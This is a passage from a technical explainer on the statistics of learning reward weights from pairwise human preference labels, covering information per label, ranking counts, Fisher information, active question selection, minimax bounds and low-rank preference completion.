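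Fast algorithms can check whether two objectives are enough. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, as it is for any larger fixed number. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no algorithm can always do this check in time that grows only polynomially with the number of outputs. Felsner and colleagues show that checking for three objectives remains hard even when no output is above a second that is itself above a third. It stays hard even if each output is comparable with at most five others.

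Order dimension is also hard to approximate. Felsner and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always estimate the order dimension of *n* items to within a factor of *n*^(1−ε), for any ε above zero. Since the dimension never exceeds *n*, even an estimate that loose would be only slightly better than guessing. These are worst-case results, and the dimension of small or regular patterns may be easy to find.

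A single wrong verdict can also change the order dimension. If the annotator wrongly says that the clear specialist is worse than the output that lacks clarity, two objectives are enough to explain all six outputs, instead of three.

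## How much information a comparison carries

With a limited number of labels, even an identified quantity is uncertain, and the amount of uncertainty depends on how much information each label carries. A pairwise label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries less if the annotator makes mistakes, and it can carry nothing about the trade-off between objectives if the developer picks the wrong pair.

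### Bits per label

A label carries a full bit only if the annotator never errs and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the annotator gives the wrong answer at random with probability *q*, the most a label can carry is

$$1-H(q),\qquad H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

Here *H* is the entropy, which measures how much uncertainty the errors create. With 10% errors, a label carries at most 0.53 bits. With 25% errors, *H* is 0.81 and a label carries at most 0.19 bits, so it takes more than five such labels to match one error-free label. With 40% errors, a label carries at most 0.03 bits, and with 50% it carries none.

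### Counting the possible rankings

Finding a ranking takes enough labels to distinguish it from every other possible ranking, and each label carries at most one bit. A hundred outputs have 100! possible rankings, and log₂(100!) is about 525, so finding an arbitrary ranking takes at least 525 error-free labels.

This number is much smaller if the developer knows every output's score on three objectives and the annotator ranks outputs by a weighted sum of those scores. The three weights can be treated as a point in space. For each pair of outputs, a plane through the origin separates the weights that favor one output from the weights that favor the other. Two sets of weights give the same ranking exactly when no plane lies between them, so each region between the planes corresponds to one ranking. A hundred outputs form 4,950 pairs, and *P* planes through the origin create at most *P*² − *P*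 + 2 regions, so at most about 24.5 million rankings are possible.

The true maximum is slightly lower because weights that tie A with B and B with C also tie A with C, so those three planes always meet in a line. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives exact formulas for this kind of arrangement and traces one of them to Thomas Cover's 1967 work. The paper counts rankings by distance from a moving point, but the same formulas apply to weighted sums.

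| Assumption about the ranking | Possible rankings | Bits | Minimum labels, no errors | Minimum labels, 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 100! | 524.8 | 525 | 2,781 |
| Weighted sum of three known scores | 24,174,152 | 24.5 | 25 | 130 |
| The same, with weights that sum to one | 12,092,026 | 23.5 | 24 | 125 |

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) uses this argument for outputs with known positions in a *d*-dimensional space. The number of possible rankings of *m* outputs grows like *m*²ᵈ, so the number of bits grows like 2*d* log₂ *m*. With *k* objectives, *d* is *k* − 1, because the overall size of the weights doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling the number of outputs in our example adds about 4 bits, or 21 labels at 25% errors. Going from three objectives to ten raises the total to about 92 bits, or 490 labels.

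These minimums assume that every label carries as much information as possible. Labels on randomly chosen pairs carry far less, because most of them already follow from earlier labels and the known scores. A result of Jamieson and Nowak implies that error-free labels on a random half of the 4,950 pairs have at most a 25% chance of determining the whole ranking in the last row of the table.

Their algorithm avoids the waste by adding outputs one at a time, in random order, and asking only about pairs whose order earlier answers don't already determine. The average number of questions over the possible rankings grows in proportion to *d* log *m*. In simulations with 100 outputs and no errors, the number of questions never exceeded twice the counting bound. Some arrangements still require at least *m* − 1 questions.

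If an annotator's errors are independent, the algorithm can repeat each question and take the majority answer. But repetition doesn't help if the annotator makes the same mistake every time. For that case, Jamieson and Nowak infer the order of two outputs from comparisons with others that probably lie between them. They tested this version on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were, using a two-dimensional map of the signals fitted to all the judgments. The algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons and disagreed with 31% of the human judgments. The map itself disagreed with 23%, so most of the disagreement did not come from using fewer labels.

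### Information about the weights

Developers often want the weights themselves rather than a ranking. Fisher information measures how precisely labels determine such numbers. Let **δ** be the list of score differences between two outputs, one for each objective, and **w** the annotator's weights. The first output wins with probability *p* = σ(**w**ᵀ**δ**). Write *y* = 1 if it wins and *y* = 0 if it loses. The logarithm of the label's probability is then

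$$\ell(\mathbf w)=y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of *p* with respect to the weights is *p*(1 − *p*)**δ**, which simplifies the derivative of ℓ to (*y* − *p*)**δ**. A surprising label, far from its predicted probability, therefore changes the estimate most. Fisher information is the average of this derivative multiplied by its own transpose:

$$\mathbf I=\mathbb E\big[(y-p)^2\big]\,\boldsymbol\delta\boldsymbol\delta^{\top}=p(1-p)\,\boldsymbol\delta\boldsymbol\delta^{\top}.$$

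The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the label, which is largest when the answer is hardest to predict. The outer product **δδ**ᵀ contains the products of every pair of score differences. It determines which combination of the weights the label gives information about, and it grows with the square of the differences. Information from independent labels adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights.

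The first factor alone determines how well labels measure the overall reward gap between two outputs.

| Reward gap | Win rate | *p*(1 − *p*) | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 952 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | about 15,000 |

The gap between two outputs is easiest to measure when they are nearly tied, but that is also when it takes the most labels to tell which one is ahead. It takes about 400 labels to put a 55% win rate two standard errors above 50%, but only a handful for a 90% win rate. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) therefore samples pairs in proportion to the variance of their labels, which gives a 50/50 pair 2.8 times as many labels as a 90/10 pair.

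The score differences also matter for learning weights. Liu and colleagues note that an informative comparison combines a large difference in features with an outcome that is not close to certain. These requirements conflict when one output is better on everything, because larger differences also make the result more predictable. If all the differences grow in proportion, the information peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better output wins 92% of the time. There is no such peak when a large gain on one objective is offset by an equally valuable loss on another, because the outcome stays at 50/50 however large the differences become.

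Suppose the weights sum to one and the annotator gives helpfulness a weight *w* of 0.75. The information about *w* in one label is then *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared difference between the helpfulness lead and the safety lead.

| Pair | Leads on helpfulness and safety | Reward gap | Information about *w* | Labels for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 2, −2 | 1 | 3.15 | 127 |
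| A against B | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 426 |
| D against A | 0, 2 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 426 |
| D against C | 2, 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 670 |
| D against B | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

D leads B by 1 on both objectives, so its overall lead is 1 whatever the weights are. Annotators therefore prefer D 73% of the time however they trade off the objectives, and their labels provide no information about that trade-off. Comparing A with B does provide this information, despite the smaller reward gap, because A is more helpful but less safe than B.

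This calculation assumes that the developer knows how noisy the annotator is. Otherwise, comparing D against B is useful too, because labels on A, B and C alone reveal only the difference between the two weights, relative to the noise. D-optimal design can balance the two kinds of pair by choosing the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the total information matrix. The determinant is zero if the comparisons give no information about some combination of weights, so this rule never uses every label on the same combination.

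### Choosing the next question

The information in a label depends on the weights, which the developer doesn't know yet. Active learning methods therefore alternate between estimating the weights and choosing the next pair. Without noise, each question that halves the remaining range of possible weights provides about one bit, as in the method of Shao and colleagues. With noisy answers, this advantage is lost when the two options are nearly tied.

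*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that keeps several estimates of the weights and measures uncertainty by how much they differ. The paper contrasts this with an older approach in which each answer rules out some of the possible weights, until all those remaining lead to the same solution. Stopping there is sensible because more precise weights would not change the decision. But choosing each question can require solving a hard optimization problem, and the older approach handles only a limited number of objectives.

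People's priorities may also fall into a few types. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) chooses questions by mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty from the answer. Some questions are meant to identify a person's type, and others to refine the weights within that type. A combined rule takes a weighted average of the two goals.

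A developer who only needs to predict preferences can also ignore uncertainty that is unlikely to change which option is predicted to win. G-optimal design, a standard method, reduces the largest variance among the predictions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also accounts for how far each prediction is from the point where the preference would flip. If the error is 1, it is unlikely to reverse a predicted gap of 5 between two options, but a predicted gap of 0.5 needs more labels.

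However, people may judge the theoretically best pairs badly. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats answers to ambiguous comparisons as unreliable and looks for informative questions that people can answer with confidence. Under the information formula, doubling the noise on a near-tie divides the information in each label by four, from 0.25 to about 0.06, which is less than the 0.105 from an ordinary pair with a gap of 2. People may judge A against C badly because, although it gives the most information about the trade-off, it also has the sharpest conflict between the objectives.

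The developer can choose annotators as well as pairs. On a near-tie, one label from a careful annotator carries as much information as four from someone twice as noisy. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use D-optimal design to choose the pair and the annotator together. These methods assume that annotators have the same reward and differ only in reliability. If careful annotators also have different priorities from the others, favoring them changes the weights inferred from the labels.

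### Minimax bounds for rewards

A minimax bound states the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove such bounds for *m* outputs that each have their own reward, with no known scores to link them. With *N* labels and noise of size *s*, and with well-chosen pairs, the best achievable total squared error is of the order

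$$\frac{s^2m^2}{N}.$$

Ordinary maximum likelihood achieves this rate. Its average squared error per output is on the order of *s*²*m*/*N*, so doubling the number of outputs doubles the number of labels needed for the same accuracy, and halving the typical error takes four times as many labels.

The constant depends on how far apart the rewards may be. Without a limit on their range, the worst-case error is unbounded, because a label carries almost no information when annotators almost always prefer the same output in a pair. The rate depends on which pairs annotators compare. The following table applies the information formula to 100 outputs with nearly equal rewards and standard noise. It shows roughly how many labels are needed to reduce the typical error in the reward difference between two outputs to 0.1.

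| Comparisons, in equal numbers | Labels |
|---|---|
| Every possible pair | 40,000 |
| Each output with one common reference output | 78,000 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, and one pair between the groups | 550,000 |
| Each output only with its neighbors in a chain | 1,330,000 |

In the chain, two outputs are 34 steps apart on average, and the errors from those steps add up. In the two-group design, every difference between the groups depends on the few labels that link them. Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error in both designs grows at least like *m*³/*N* in the worst case, rather than *m*²/*N*. Low connectivity causes the same problem for reward models.

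Annotators don't need to compare every pair of outputs. According to Fang and colleagues, maximum likelihood can estimate all the rewards accurately from random comparisons if each pair of the *m* outputs is included with probability about (log *m*)/*m*. With 1,000 outputs, that means comparing each one with roughly seven others, up to a constant factor. If the random comparisons were much sparser, some outputs would probably have no links to the rest.

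Using numerical scores instead of pairwise labels changes only the constant factor in the error rate, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. Asking people to pick the best of several outputs, instead of the better of two, also changes only the constant when everyone shares one reward. When people's rewards differ, three-way choices can identify mixtures of preferences that pairs cannot.

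Known scores help much more, because there are only *k* weights to learn instead of *m* separate rewards. When the compared pairs are nearly tied, the average squared error over them is about 4*k*/*N*. A typical error of 0.1 then requires about 1,200 labels for three weights, compared with 40,000 for 100 unrelated rewards. The number of labels again grows like 1/ε² for an error of ε, the rate Cherukuri and Lala state for weights.

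*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a version for a developer who chooses from a finite list of candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − *q*, the squared error in the reward differences, summed over all the labels, is below a constant times log(*M*/*q*), where *M* is the number of candidates. Squaring the number of candidates therefore at most doubles the number of labels needed, much as it doubles the number of bits in the counting bound. The paper gives the constant as 2*e*, about 5.4, but it should be 4*e*², about 30, because the proof uses 1/(2*e*) as a lower limit on the slope of the logistic curve, and converting squared errors requires the square of that limit.

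### Sample sizes for tables of many annotators

When many annotators share a few objectives, the table of their rewards has a low rank *r*, at most the number of objectives. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, study how many labels it takes to predict every annotator's preferences on every output. With *n* annotators and *m* outputs, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors, each annotator must give about

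$$r\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

labels, and that this many are enough. The formula comes from counting unknowns. Each annotator has *r* weights, and each output has *r* scores, so there are about *r*(*n* + *m*) numbers to learn. The annotators share the work of learning the scores, but each must supply the information about their own weights.

*Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu, 2018) reaches a total of the same order and extends the result to longer rankings. It compares that total with the number of free values in an *n* × *m* table of rank *r*, which is *r*(*n* + *m*) − *r*².

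| Rank | Annotators | Outputs | Labels per annotator | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 500 | 6 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 2.1 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 22 | 22,000 |

Doubling the number of distinct objectives doubles the total number of labels needed. Adding annotators lowers the number that each must give, but never below *r*, while adding outputs raises it. If the developer learned each annotator's preferences separately, each annotator would instead have to give a number of labels proportional to *m* times a logarithmic factor.

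The table shows how the required number of labels grows and is not a labeling budget. The upper bound of Park and colleagues also includes the square of log(*n* + *m*), which raises the first row from 3 labels to about 160, before any constant. Halving the guaranteed excess error or doubling all the rewards roughly quadruples the number of labels required. The bound of Oh and colleagues is even more sensitive to the range of the rewards. Widening the range by 1 multiplies their guaranteed error by about 400. In their simulations, however, the error grew at most in proportion to the range, so they attribute this sensitivity to a weakness of the proof.

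Both results bound the average error over the table, which can hide large errors for a few people. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) proves the first bounds on the largest error anywhere in such a table when annotators have different preferences. Instead of a weighted sum, each person's reward can be any sufficiently smooth function of a few hidden features of the output, which makes the table only approximately low-rank. The method favors a simple structure in the win probabilities rather than in the rewards, then corrects the resulting bias to give confidence intervals for individual people.

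Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, apply similar ideas to a table of chatbots' abilities on different tasks. They first fit the whole table, then use fresh data to refine the hidden scores for each chatbot and each task. They tested the method on comparisons of 30 leading models in ten categories from LM Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. When labels were scarce, sharing information across tasks identified the top models much better than separate Bradley-Terry fits. For each task, the method also classifies each model as certainly in the top group, certainly outside it or unresolved. The mathematics is the same if the rows stand for annotators instead of tasks.

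Chatbot preference data rarely fit this setting directly. If every label concerns a new prompt with two new outputs, *N* labels involve 2*N* outputs, so the requirement *r*(*n* + *m*) exceeds *N* however many labels the developer collects. The model must therefore link the outputs, for example through shared features. In the model of Lee and colleagues, known traits of the annotators interact with known features of the outputs. With 10 traits and 4,096 features, an unrestricted model has 40,960 parameters to learn, while a rank-two model has only about 8,200. The guaranteed upper limit on the loss from imperfect estimates is proportional to the square root of the ratio of parameters to labels. The low-rank model therefore needs about a fifth as many labels for the same guaranteed accuracy.

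### Errors that shrink and ambiguities that remain

Standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√*N* because each label adds information. If each label carries no information about a quantity, the total is zero for any *N*. The table gives approximate standard errors for the annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

| Quantity to learn | Labels on | 1,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
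| A's reward lead over B | A against B | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| Helpfulness weight, scores known | A against C | 0.018 | 0.0018 |
| Helpfulness weight, scores known | D against B | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Helpfulness weight, scores unknown | All pairs | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| A's reward level | All pairs | Undetermined | Undetermined |

D against B is the wrong pair to compare, and the developer can fix the problem by asking about A against C instead. The last two rows require a different kind of evidence, such as per-objective labels or safe/unsafe labels.

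A developer can look for such problems before collecting labels by computing the information matrix for the planned comparisons at plausible values of the unknowns. If the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, the labels carry no information about some combination of the unknowns. If an eigenvalue is small but positive, the labels determine the corresponding combination, but only with many labels. This happens, for example, when labels are pooled from two opposing groups of almost equal size.

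The matrix only describes small changes to an explanation, so it can't reveal every ambiguity. For instance, swapping two unnamed objectives gives a distant explanation that fits equally well, even if the labels carry plenty of information about small changes to either objective.

It also assumes that the model of the annotator is correct. If it isn't, the standard error keeps shrinking, but around the wrong value.
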